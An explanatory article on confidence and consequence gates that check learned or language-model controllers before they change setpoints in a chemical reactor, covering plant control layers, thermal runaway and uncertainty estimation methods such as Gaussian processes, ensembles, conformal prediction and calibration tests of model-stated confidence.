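# Confidence gates for AI in chemical process control: when a learned controller may change a setpoint

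## How is a chemical plant controlled, and where could an AI act?

A confidence gate is a check between an AI and the equipment it controls. Before each action, software estimates how reliable the AI's judgement is in the current situation, and the gate blocks the action if the estimate is too low. Researchers are testing such gates in chemical plants with learned controllers, which get their behaviour from training on data instead of from equations written by an engineer. A learned controller may work well for months and then encounter a feedstock or a fault unlike anything in its training. How much the gate matters then depends on what else in the plant could keep a bad decision from bursting a vessel, so this section describes the existing equipment first.

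The example throughout is an invented reactor, a stirred tank with a cooling jacket. Raw material flows in continuously and reacts, giving off heat. The tank normally runs at 80 °C. A high alarm sounds at 90 °C, and at 100 °C a separate safety system stops the feed. An AI may propose a new temperature target every five minutes.

### The layers, from the valves up

Sensors and valves form the bottom layer. In the example, the main ones are a thermometer in the tank and a valve on the cooling water. The basic process control system (BPCS) sits above them and keeps the plant running normally. It consists largely of feedback loops, each of which reads a measurement, compares it with a target value called the setpoint, and moves a valve to reduce the difference, called the error. If the tank reads 82 °C against a setpoint of 80 °C, the loop opens the cooling valve further. Most loops use PID control,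 which calculates the valve movement from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

A plant may have thousands of these loops, and nobody runs them all from one central calculation. In Control Global (2011), Sigurd Skogestad, a professor of chemical engineering in Norway, describes how engineers usually divide the work by speed. Feedback loops act within seconds and supervisory control within minutes. Optimising one part of the plant takes about an hour, optimising the whole site takes about a day, and production scheduling covers weeks. Each layer passes its decisions to the layer below as setpoints. This is convenient for adding an AI, because a setpoint is a number that any source of decisions can supply.

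The supervisory layer looks at several variables together. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control*, an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, draws the line there: regulatory loops handle each variable on its own, while the layer above considers how a set of variables affects a whole process unit. Its best-known tool is model predictive control (MPC). As Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, set it out, MPC repeatedly solves an optimisation problem which in simplified form reads

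$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{l=1}^{N} \left( \lVert \hat{x}_l - x_s \rVert_Q + \lVert u_{l-1} - u_s \rVert_S \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_l$ is the plant state that a model predicts $l$ steps ahead, $x_s$ is the target state, the $u$ terms are the control moves, $u_s$ is their value at the target, and $Q$ and $S$ weight the two kinds of deviation. The solution must stay within the plant's limits at every step. The controller applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Real-time optimisation, the layer above MPC, uses prices and a steady-state model to pick the most profitable setpoints every few hours or days.

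Skogestad notes in *Plantwide process control* that model predictive control (MPC) has been around since the 1970s but is still used mostly in refineries and large petrochemical plants. In other plants, the supervisory layer consists of simpler logic and an operator in a control room.

That person also handles whatever the loops cannot. An alarm alerts the operator to a departure from normal conditions that needs timely action. In the example, a reading of 90 °C means that someone should find out why the cooling is not keeping up. But people are a weak layer of protection. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms and training, the figure may improve to one in a hundred.

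If the operator fails too, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Each protective action it can take, such as stopping the feed when the tank reaches 100 °C, is a safety instrumented function (SIF). The automatic action is called a trip, and a demand is an event in which the process reaches a condition that a protective function must act on. HSE asks designers to keep protective systems sufficiently independent of ordinary control, so that one fault does not disable both, and says that a trip should not reset itself without good justification. How quickly an SIS must finish acting depends on the chemistry, so no single response time fits every system.

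Last comes the relief valve, which opens under excess pressure and sends the contents somewhere safe. It needs no computer.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a reactor and distillation column with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety instrumented functions. They point out that the basic process control system regulates normal running and the safety instrumented system guards against specified hazards, but neither necessarily works out the best repair after a fault. Someone still has to notice that a pump has failed and start the spare. Much of the interest in AI supervisors comes from this gap.

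These layers protect only while they are switched on. AIChE (2019) describes an accident in which a vessel burst and injured 29 people. The pressure controller was in manual mode so that an operator could push slurry through the system before it solidified. The high-pressure interlock, which should have blocked the excess pressure, was bypassed. Staff had also disabled the relief valves because the valves had leaked after earlier openings. The site routinely bypassed safeguards to keep production going. A confidence gate that blocks too many sensible actions will tempt people to bypass it as well.

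### Why a few degrees matter

Many industrial reactions are exothermic, meaning they release heat. HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that the reaction rate, and with it the heat output, doubles for every 10 °C rise. Heat removal grows much more slowly, in proportion to the temperature difference between the tank and its cooling jacket. Thermal runaway begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket removes it. The surplus heat warms the tank, which speeds up the reaction and produces more heat.

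To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose the example reactor produces 1 unit of heat at 80 °C, and the jacket removes 0.1 unit for every degree by which the tank is hotter than the jacket. The jacket is normally at 70 °C, and it falls to 50 °C when the cooling valve is wide open.

| Tank temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed, jacket at 70 °C | Heat removed, jacket at 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
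| 80 °C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 90 °C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 °C | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 110 °C | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose that the cooling valve sticks in its normal position. A disturbance that lifts the tank to 85 °C dies away by itself, because the jacket then removes 1.5 units against 1.41 produced. Above 90 °C, production exceeds removal and the temperature keeps climbing. If the valve does open fully, the point of no return moves up to about 104 °C, so a trip at 100 °C has only a few degrees in hand. (These sums leave out the raw material that the reaction uses up, which eventually ends a real runaway, often too late.)

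A bad setpoint can do harm less visibly. Suppose the AI raises the target from 80 °C to 88 °C. The loop adjusts the cooling, the tank settles at 88 °C, the temperature display is as steady as before and the alarm stays silent. But above roughly 85 °C in this reactor, each further degree increases the heat produced more than the heat the jacket removes at a fixed valve position, so the valve must keep moving to hold the tank steady. If the valve stuck, the tank would drift back to 80 °C after a small upset there, but at 88 °C a small upward nudge would start a runaway.

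The danger in a runaway reaction usually comes from the pressure it develops. HSE's guidance on reaction hazards explains that this pressure can destroy the vessel, even though the temperature of the reactants may not itself be a major hazard. Laboratories therefore measure the time from the onset of a runaway to its peak heat output, called the time to maximum rate, and designers compare it with the time that protective measures need. Heat production grows with the volume of the tank and heat removal with its surface, so a reaction that is easily controlled in a laboratory flask can produce heat faster than the cooling in a production vessel can remove it.

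In *Incidents in the Chemical Industry Due to Thermal-Runaway Chemical Reactions*, Barton and Nolan reviewed 189 runaways that occurred between 1962 and 1987 in British batch reactors, which process one load at a time. Four people died and 82 were injured, generally while operators were trying to regain control. About a fifth of the 169 incidents with a known cause involved temperature control. In some cases, a probe was in the wrong place, a polymer coating slowed a thermometer's response, or the control system failed and shut off the cooling water. Barton and Nolan warn that under-reporting makes the counts statistically unreliable, and the figures are old. The causes still matter for a learned controller because it would rely on the same badly placed or coated probes.

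### Why the plant cannot simply stop

Alhazmi (2026) argues in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that a chemical plant has no equivalent to a driverless train braking to a halt when it meets something it cannot handle. Shutting down loses production and takes the plant through shutdown and start-up, the phases in which accidents are concentrated.

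The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operations. It also cites a 2010 study of refineries that put half of all incidents in start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The fivefold figure goes back to a survey of large property losses from 1992, so it is better evidence that start-ups are riskier than of how much riskier they are today. The board's own cases are less skewed towards start-ups. The CSB (2005) classed three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 as catastrophes during the start-up of continuous equipment, although those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

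Many things happen at once during start-up, and operators run many of the normally automatic systems by hand. At the Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, a runaway reaction blew up a vessel and killed two people while staff were restarting a unit after a long outage. The company had upgraded the control system during the outage. According to the CSB, staff restarted the unit without testing and calibrating the equipment, and the operators had too little training on the new controls.

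If the gate shut down the example reactor whenever the AI's confidence was low, it would avoid a doubtful setpoint but introduce the risk of a restart. It is usually better to refuse the new setpoint and keep the plant running on the old one.

### Where an AI could act

An AI can advise the operator, change setpoints, or move valves directly. As it takes over more of the work of people and conventional control loops, there is less time to catch a mistake.

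The mildest role for an AI is advising operators. Neve's *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* presents AI as a "sidecar": if a cooling-water pump fails, it suggests what the operators should do and in which order, while the safety system stays unchanged. Following such advice without checking it can still be dangerous. Neve describes an AI that recommended replacing a temperature sensor when the actual fault was a sticky fuel valve. The plant restarted with the fault still in place, and a furnace caught fire.

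An AI with authority over setpoints works in the supervisory layer, and the feedback loops carry out its decisions. Most recent work on language models uses this arrangement. The model receives a written summary of the plant's measurements and alarms and returns a proposed action, often with its reasoning. In Rosenthal's *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), the supervisor returns two purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes and has no access to the valves. Alhazmi allows the model more kinds of action: adjusting setpoints within validated limits, switching on protective components that engineers have already built, running an approved procedure, doing nothing, or starting an orderly shutdown. The model has no command for moving a valve. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM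 Agents* (2026) covers the same arrangement, as well as cases in which the agent switches the plant between operating modes, for example to send material by a different route.

Reinforcement learning is the other main approach. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself until the rewards are high. The result is a policy, a function that takes measurements and returns an action. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reviews applications from continuous process control to supply chains. The designer chooses what counts as an action. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the action is a set of recipe and PID parameters for a simulated polymer reactor. This requires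 far fewer decisions per batch than moment-to-moment control, which should make training easier and hard limits easier to respect.

The action can also be the valve opening itself. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy that reads temperatures in a simulated stirred tank and picks a valve opening between 0 and 1. The reward falls as the reactant concentration moves away from its reference and as the valve opens wider. The deployed version, though, passes the learned function through a conventional feedback controller. AI has controlled valves directly outside simulation, for example at an ENEOS plant in Japan. This remains the hardest case to supervise, because a controller that acts every few seconds leaves little time to examine each move.

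Neve objects that shutdowns, interlocks and PID loops must be deterministic, and that when hydrocarbons are under high pressure "a probabilistic guess is unacceptable". Skogestad dismisses machine learning for process control because it needs more data than plants can supply and can start only once the plant has been running. This objection applies most strongly to controllers that learn from a plant's own records, and less to Alhazmi's language model, which received no training on the process. Neve's objection is a good reason to keep an AI away from the trip at 100 °C, but it does not rule out an AI that proposes setpoints to a deterministic loop, provided that something checks the proposals. The check is needed because the loop will hold a tank at 88 °C if given that setpoint.

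### What a gate does

The AI in the example proposes only setpoints. It makes one proposal every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, which is too many for a person to review carefully. A gate that wrongly let through one proposal in ten thousand would still pass about ten bad ones a year.

A confidence gate handles each proposal in four steps:

1. **Estimate.** Software puts a number on the uncertainty behind the proposal. Suppose that the AI proposes 88 °C, and the estimate is that its forecast of the tank temperature could be wrong by 6 °C.
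2. **Test.** The gate compares the number with a limit that engineers have fixed in advance, here 2 °C.
3. **Permit or refuse.** Six is more than two, so the gate refuses. Some gates can also cut the move down to a smaller one.
4. **Fall back.** Something else now controls the plant. In the simplest case, the loop carries on with the old setpoint of 80 °C.

A consequence gate predicts how a proposed action would affect the plant instead of assessing the AI. It uses a digital twin, which is a running simulation of the plant. The gate starts the twin from the plant's current state and applies the proposed action to it. Rosenthal's gate simulates 30 minutes ahead and checks the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve positions. If the simulated plant would break any limit, the gate blocks the proposal and reinstates the last target it accepted.

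The two gates can give opposite results for the same proposal. If the twin predicts that a setpoint of 88 °C will bring the tank to a peak of 89 °C, a consequence gate with its limit at the 90 °C alarm allows the change, while the confidence gate above blocks it. If the AI proposes 92 °C with very high confidence, the confidence gate allows the change and the consequence gate blocks it. A confidence gate fails when the AI is confident but wrong, and a consequence gate fails when the twin is wrong, which can happen because every twin leaves something out. Rosenthal's assumes that any feed disturbance stays constant after the simulation starts, and Alhazmi's has no information about the true disturbance.

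The SIS compares the measured temperature with 100 °C and stops the feed if the tank reaches that limit, whether the cause was an AI, an operator or a broken pump. It doesn't receive the proposal or any measure of confidence in it. Vyas and Mercangöz give their language-model agents no way to bypass it. A bad setpoint that passes a gate and drives the tank to 100 °C places a demand on the SIS, which has its own small chance of failing. Under HSE's guidance, designers should already take the failure rates of ordinary controllers into account where those failures can raise the demand rate.

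## How can a controller estimate how sure it is?

The confidence gate in the example rejected a setpoint of 88 °C because the forecast of the tank temperature could be wrong by 6 °C. A learned controller does not estimate this error by default. A reinforcement-learning policy returns an action for any measurements it receives, even ones unlike its training data, and an ordinary neural network predicts a single temperature without an error estimate. Engineers have to add the estimate, and different methods account for different causes of error.

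### Noise and ignorance

Suppose the example reactor has run for two years at setpoints between 78 and 84 °C, and software must now forecast the peak temperature after a move to 88 °C. If operators made that move a hundred times, the peak would differ slightly each time, because the raw material and cooling water vary from hour to hour. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and random disturbance, and more data does not remove it. The records also contain nothing above 84 °C, which causes epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of knowledge or data. A few careful runs at 85, 86 and 87 °C would reduce it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) also counts uncertainty from a model of the wrong form or badly chosen parameters as epistemic.

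An engineer who knows how much the peaks vary can leave a margin below the alarm. When the uncertainty comes from ignorance, the engineer can't tell how large the margin should be, so it is sensible to hold back or gather data. Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on the instruments, though. Variation in the raw material is noise to a controller that cannot measure it, but becomes predictable once somebody installs an analyser on the feed.

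Uncertainty can also enter the calculation at different points. The measurement may be slightly wrong, as when the thermometer reads 80.0 °C and the tank is at 80.3 °C. Even with a perfect thermometer, the current state of the plant may be uncertain, because there may be no sensor for the amount of unreacted material in the tank. After a cool spell, in which the reaction slows and feed accumulates, a tank at 80 °C can hold far more unreacted material than usual. Even when the state is known exactly, the model may be wrong about what happens at 88 °C.

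### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process forecasts by comparing the present situation with recorded ones, and its uncertainty grows as the resemblance weakens. Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, used Gaussian processes to control a simulated polymerisation reactor. For a situation $z$, made up of the current measurements and the proposed control move, the forecast $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$ are

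$$\mu(z) = k(z)^T (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} Y$$

$$\sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - k(z)^T (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k(z)$$

Here $Y$ lists the recorded outcomes, $k(z)$ holds the similarity between $z$ and each record, $K$ holds the similarities among the records, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes. The variance starts at $k(z,z)$, its value with no data, and falls by an amount that depends on how closely the records resemble $z$. For a single input, the similarity function that Tan and colleagues chose reads

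$$k(z_i,z_j) = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(z_i - z_j)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation with no data and $\ell$ sets how quickly the similarity fades.

With one noise-free record from the example reactor, at a setpoint of 82 °C, and with $s$ = 5 °C and $\ell$ = 4 °C, the standard deviation of the forecast is 1.2 °C at a setpoint of 83 °C and 4.7 °C at 88 °C. It levels off at 5.0 °C by 95 °C, so an absurd setpoint of 150 °C would get the same value. The variance formula doesn't contain the outcomes $Y$, so a run of bad forecasts leaves the stated uncertainty unchanged until somebody refits $s$, $\ell$ and the noise.

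A Gaussian process estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, $\sigma^2(z)$ for ignorance and $\sigma_n^2$ for noise. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, prefer Gaussian processes to ensembles for this reason and because Gaussian processes work with small datasets. They train a policy on a Gaussian process model of a bioprocess and penalise it for entering regions where the model's epistemic uncertainty is high. Tan and colleagues began with the records of one batch and refitted the model after each new batch. After four rounds, the tracking error was 83% lower than in the first batch.

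The computation needed for one prediction grows with the square of the number of records. A year of five-minute records from the example reactor has 105,120 entries, and the square of that is about 11 billion. A sparse Gaussian process approximates the records with a smaller set of points. With 200 points, the square is 40,000, so a prediction is easy to compute between two proposals.

Forecasting a peak takes several steps, because each predicted temperature feeds the next prediction. Tan and colleagues carry the uncertainty forward with an approximation that, for a single temperature, is

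$$\sigma_{j+1}^2 = \sigma^2(z_j) + a^2 \sigma_j^2$$

where $a$ is the size to which one degree of error grows or shrinks in one step. The starting value $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, so the sum covers errors in both the thermometer and the model. Suppose that the starting error is 0.3 °C and that each five-minute step adds a fresh model error of 0.5 °C. In a well-cooled tank where upsets fade, with $a$ = 0.8, the uncertainty after half an hour is 0.8 °C. In a tank close to runaway, with $a$ = 1.2, it is 2.3 °C. The same model deserves much less trust where the chemistry amplifies its errors.

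Uncertainty about the plant's state gets less attention. Tan and colleagues assume that sensors measure every state, with random noise as the only error. In the example reactor, no sensor measures the unreacted material, so this calculation would give the same result for a tank at 80 °C whether or not it had just been through a cool spell.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train on the same task from different random starting points. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer. Suppose five networks forecast the peak temperature after a setpoint change as 84, 85, 85, 86 and 90 °C. Their mean is 86 °C, and their sample standard deviation, 2.35 °C, serves as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If each network also estimates a noise standard deviation of 1 °C, adding the variances gives a total standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2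 + 2.35^2}$, or 2.55 °C.

Nearly all of this spread comes from one network. Without its forecast of 90 °C, the mean would be 85 °C and the standard deviation 0.82 °C. That network may have picked up a pattern the others missed, or it may have trained badly, and the standard deviation doesn't show which. An operator would probably still want to know that one network in five forecasts a high alarm.

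Five networks require five training runs and five predictions per decision, which is no burden when the controller makes one decision every five minutes. However, the networks can agree and still be wrong. Lawal and colleagues point out that a common type of network extrapolates in a straight line beyond its training data. The networks' predictions may diverge there or stay parallel, and their spread reveals that the situation is new only if they diverge. Networks trained on the same two years of records also share the faults in those records, such as a thermometer that read 2 °C low throughout.

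Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of forecasts from a single network. During training, dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, repeats the forecast many times (100 in the tests by Lawal and colleagues) and uses the mean and spread as with an ensemble. This takes less training time than an ensemble, but the spread depends partly on the share of units the engineer chooses to switch off. According to Lawal and colleagues, the intervals are often too narrow in regions that the training data did not cover.

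### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors and works with any kind of model. An engineer sets aside $n$ cases that the model did not train on, lets the model forecast each one, and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. If the engineer accepts a share $\alpha$ of misses, the half-width of the interval is the $k$-th smallest error, where the rule in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives

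$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration errors and 95% coverage, $k$ is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the half-width is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 °C, a forecast of 83 °C becomes an interval from 81.2 to 84.8 °C.

The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same mix as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and 190 of those places lie inside the interval. The errors need not follow a bell curve, and the model need not be good, though a bad model gets wide intervals. The condition that the new case and the calibration cases are interchangeable is called exchangeability.

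Higher coverage requires a longer list of errors. A 95% interval needs at least 19 and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list. The errors should also come from separate occasions, since readings taken five minutes apart on one quiet afternoon are nearly the same case counted repeatedly. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on turbofan data, they held out whole engines because consecutive readings from one engine are too similar.

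The promised 95% coverage is an average over everything the plant does. Suppose the example reactor runs steadily 90% of the time and changes setpoint during the other 10%, which is when the gate acts. Intervals that cover 99% of the steady cases but only 59% of the changes still reach 95% overall.

The simplest version also has the same width everywhere, so a forecast for 88 °C would get the same 1.8 °C as one for 82 °C. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) uses a more flexible form, conformalised quantile regression. Two additional networks predict a lower limit $l(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$ for the next measurement. For each calibration case, the engineer computes how far the true value $y$ falls outside them,

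$$E = \max\left(l(x) - y,\; y - u(x)\right)$$

and then moves both limits outwards by a high quantile of these scores. The band can now be wide where the process is noisy and narrow where it is calm. But the two networks learn the spread of the recorded data, so the band has no reason to widen where there is no data.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. If too few cases are similar, it returns an infinite interval, which a gate can easily treat as a reason to refuse the setpoint change. The method needs a sample of inputs from the new conditions to calculate the weights.

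*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats exchangeability as a formal version of what plant engineers call a stable, in-control process. It also uses past errors to score how unusual a new observation is. If 3 of 199 earlier errors are at least as large as the new one, the score, known as a conformal p-value, is (3 + 1)/200, or 0.02. A low value warns that the plant may no longer be running as it did during calibration, in which case the guarantee on the intervals no longer holds. This warning is available only after someone has measured the outcome.

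### Novelty detection with T² and Q

A different approach leaves the AI's forecast aside and asks whether the plant's present measurements look normal. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of measurements that vary together in normal running and keeps the most important ones. In the form that Vyas and Mercangöz use in their simulated plant, each new set of readings is rescaled to a vector $z$, in which zero means average and one means one standard deviation above it. The software projects $z$ onto the retained combinations $P$, which gives the scores $t = zP$, and computes

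$$T^2 = t\,\Lambda^{-1} t^T \qquad\qquad Q = \lVert z - tP^T \rVert^2$$

where $\Lambda$ holds the normal variance of each score. $T^2$ grows when the plant moves unusually far in a familiar pattern. $Q$ grows when the measurements no longer fit the pattern.

An example with two measurements shows the difference between $T^2$ and $Q$. In the example reactor, the control loop opens the cooling valve when the tank gets hotter, so temperature and valve opening rise together. Suppose their correlation is 0.8 and the analysis keeps one combination of the two. If both measurements are 3 standard deviations above normal, $T^2$ is 10, against a 99% limit of about 6.6, and $Q$ is zero. The plant is running under heavy load, but temperature and valve opening are still related as usual. If the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations high while the valve is 1.5 standard deviations more closed than usual,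 $T^2$ is zero and $Q$ is 4.5, against a limit of about 1.3. Neither reading is unusual enough on its own to set off an alarm, but a warm tank with a valve more closed than usual suggests a stuck valve or a faulty thermometer.

Vyas and Mercangöz fed their monitor 42 values, made up of 34 measurements and eight control-loop outputs. They included the loop outputs because a loop can hide a fault by compensating for it, for example by opening a valve further and further to keep the temperature at its setpoint. They fitted the monitor to 3,040 samples of normal running, about 25 hours of simulated operation, and kept 23 combinations of these values that explain 95.6% of the variance. For each limit they took the larger of the textbook value and the 99th percentile of the training data, which raised the $T^2$ limit from 42.1 to 67.9. The textbook formula assumes bell-shaped data, and using it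 unadjusted would have caused many more false alarms.

The monitor confirms a fault after three consecutive samples over a limit. In four tests, confirmation took 1 minute for a biased pressure sensor, 1.5 minutes for a loss of condenser cooling, 2 minutes for a failed pump and 8.5 minutes for a valve that degraded gradually. With the biased sensor, $Q$ rose almost at once because the false pressure no longer matched the other readings. The larger response in $T^2$ came about half an hour later, after the control loop had acted on the false reading and pushed the plant itself out of its normal range.

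Neither statistic measures anything about the AI or its proposal. If the example reactor is running normally at 80 °C, $T^2$ and $Q$ stay low however strange the proposed setpoint is. If engineers added the proposed setpoint to the measurements, 88 °C would stand out as a value not found in the records, but the statistics would still give no estimate of how hot the tank would get.

### Do the numbers mean what they claim?

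A confidence estimate is well calibrated if it matches how often forecasts made with that confidence prove right. To check this, engineers collect forecasts and their outcomes, then count how often the forecasts were right at each confidence level. The table shows invented results for 200 forecasts of the example reactor's temperature, each with four intervals at different confidence levels.

| Stated coverage | Expected inside the interval | Found inside | Actual coverage | Gap |
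|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 84 | 42% | 8 points |
| 80% | 160 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 180 | 164 | 82% | 8 points |
| 95% | 190 | 178 | 89% | 6 points |

The intervals are too narrow at every level, so this forecaster is overconfident. The average gap, 8 points, is the expected calibration error (ECE), and the largest gap, 10 points, is the maximum calibration error. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 200 separate forecasts, the number of outcomes inside a true 95% interval would typically vary by about three, and here it is 12 below the expected number.

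A gate needs confidence estimates that are well calibrated and that also discriminate, meaning that bad proposals get lower confidence than good ones. Suppose nine in ten of the AI's proposals are sound and the estimator gives every proposal 90% confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such constant confidence has an ECE of zero, although right and wrong answers get the same score.

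Intervals have a similar loophole, since a range from 0 to 200 °C always contains the true value. The Winkler score closes it by penalizing width as well as misses. At 95% confidence, the penalty is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. An interval from 81 to 85 °C gets a penalty of 4 if the peak is 84 °C and 44 if the peak is 86 °C.

Engineers can use a calibration table to correct the estimator, for example by widening its intervals until the counts match. But in *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026) object that in many plants the true values come from slow laboratory analysis, and that keeping some of them back for calibration is expensive. They therefore compared methods without any correction, using soft sensors, which are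 models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from easily measured ones.

One task was to estimate the concentration of an ingredient in a simulated 100,000-litre penicillin fermenter from light-scattering spectra. Ma and colleagues trained the models on 60 batches and tested them on 30 others. The second task was to estimate the carbon monoxide left in the gas at a working ammonia plant from 26 continuous measurements. Carbon monoxide poisons the catalyst, and the laboratory result comes late. Here they trained the models on the first 80% of the plant's records and tested them on the last 20%. The table gives the ECE for six of the seven methods, averaged over five runs.

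| Method | Penicillin simulation | Ammonia plant |
|---|---|---|
| Single model that estimates only noise | 13.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Ensemble | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Variational inference (a separate bell curve for each model parameter) | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Langevin sampling (noisy training steps that yield many models) | 20.4 | 2.0 |
| Diffusion sampler (a network trained to generate models) | 4.3 | 0.8 |

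Dropout did worse than the single model on both tasks. Variational inference and Langevin sampling each did well on one task and badly on the other, so a good result on one process is weak evidence for another. The ensemble did better than the single model on both tasks, though on the ammonia data the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. Adding networks did not help on that data, where an ensemble of four had an ECE of 2.1 points and one of 128 had 2.3. The diffusion sampler came first, but Ma and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also proposed that method.

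Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including the output of a power plant, the strength of concrete and the remaining life of turbofan engines. When the test cases resembled the training data, 95% conformal intervals contained at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. In the hardest tests, such as predicting the power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours from the cooler ones, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval, and no method was reliably better than the rest. The weighted conformal method gave no interval in 85% of these cases. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports a similar drop for the tensile strength of steel, where 90% intervals contained under 38% of the measurements from a data source held out of training. Good calibration on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration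 in unfamiliar conditions. One simple precaution in *SteelAgent* is to keep tracking how often the intervals contain the measured value during use, and to investigate when that rate falls below the intended level.

### Asking a language model

A language model will output a confidence level if prompted for one. The prompt has to specify a prediction that can be checked, such as that the tank will stay below 90 °C for the next 30 minutes. "I am 85% confident in this action" can't be checked against a record because it could refer to the diagnosis, the setpoint or the outcome.

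ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 unpublished four-choice questions, with three runs each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The measure was the Brier score,

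$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

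These scores are easier to judge when compared with the score for stating the same confidence on every question. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, and stating 76% for every question would have scored about 0.18. It scored 0.103, so its stated confidence does help separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time, and a constant 55% would have scored about 0.25. Its stated confidence scored worse than that, so a gate would do better to ignore it. Within the GPT-5 family, the lowest reasoning setting scored 0.141 and the standard one 0.117, so a plant that limits the model's reasoning to save time may get worse confidence estimates.

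None of the questions concerned a chemical plant, and the human baseline is a single person. The scores also can't be carried over to the models' successors, since Flash-Lite was among the newest tested. An engineer would have to repeat the test with questions about the plant.

Small models are a particular concern because they can run on a plant's own computers. Vyas and Mercangöz used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in this way. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of about this size state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities a model assigns to its own words as it writes an answer distinguish right answers from wrong ones considerably better than its stated confidence does. A plant can get these probabilities from models it runs itself, but often not from commercial models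 accessed online.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research that seems to conflict with this, in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was more reliable than their word probabilities. Both findings can be true, because one concerns calibration and the other discrimination. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) partly explains why stated confidence can be poor. In the models it examined, the internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but the stated confidence follows a nearly unrelated internal signal. Reading the first signal and steering the output to match it reduced the calibration error, but this too requires access to the inside of the model.

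The alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If seven of ten answers propose a setpoint of 82 °C, two propose 80 °C and one proposes 88 °C, the agreement is 70%. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) applies this idea to numerical predictions on simulated penicillin data by running a language model repeatedly and using the spread of the predictions as an interval. Its plots show narrower intervals where the predictions were more accurate. This suggests that interval width can discriminate between more and less accurate predictions, but the plots do not establish that the intervals have the right width.

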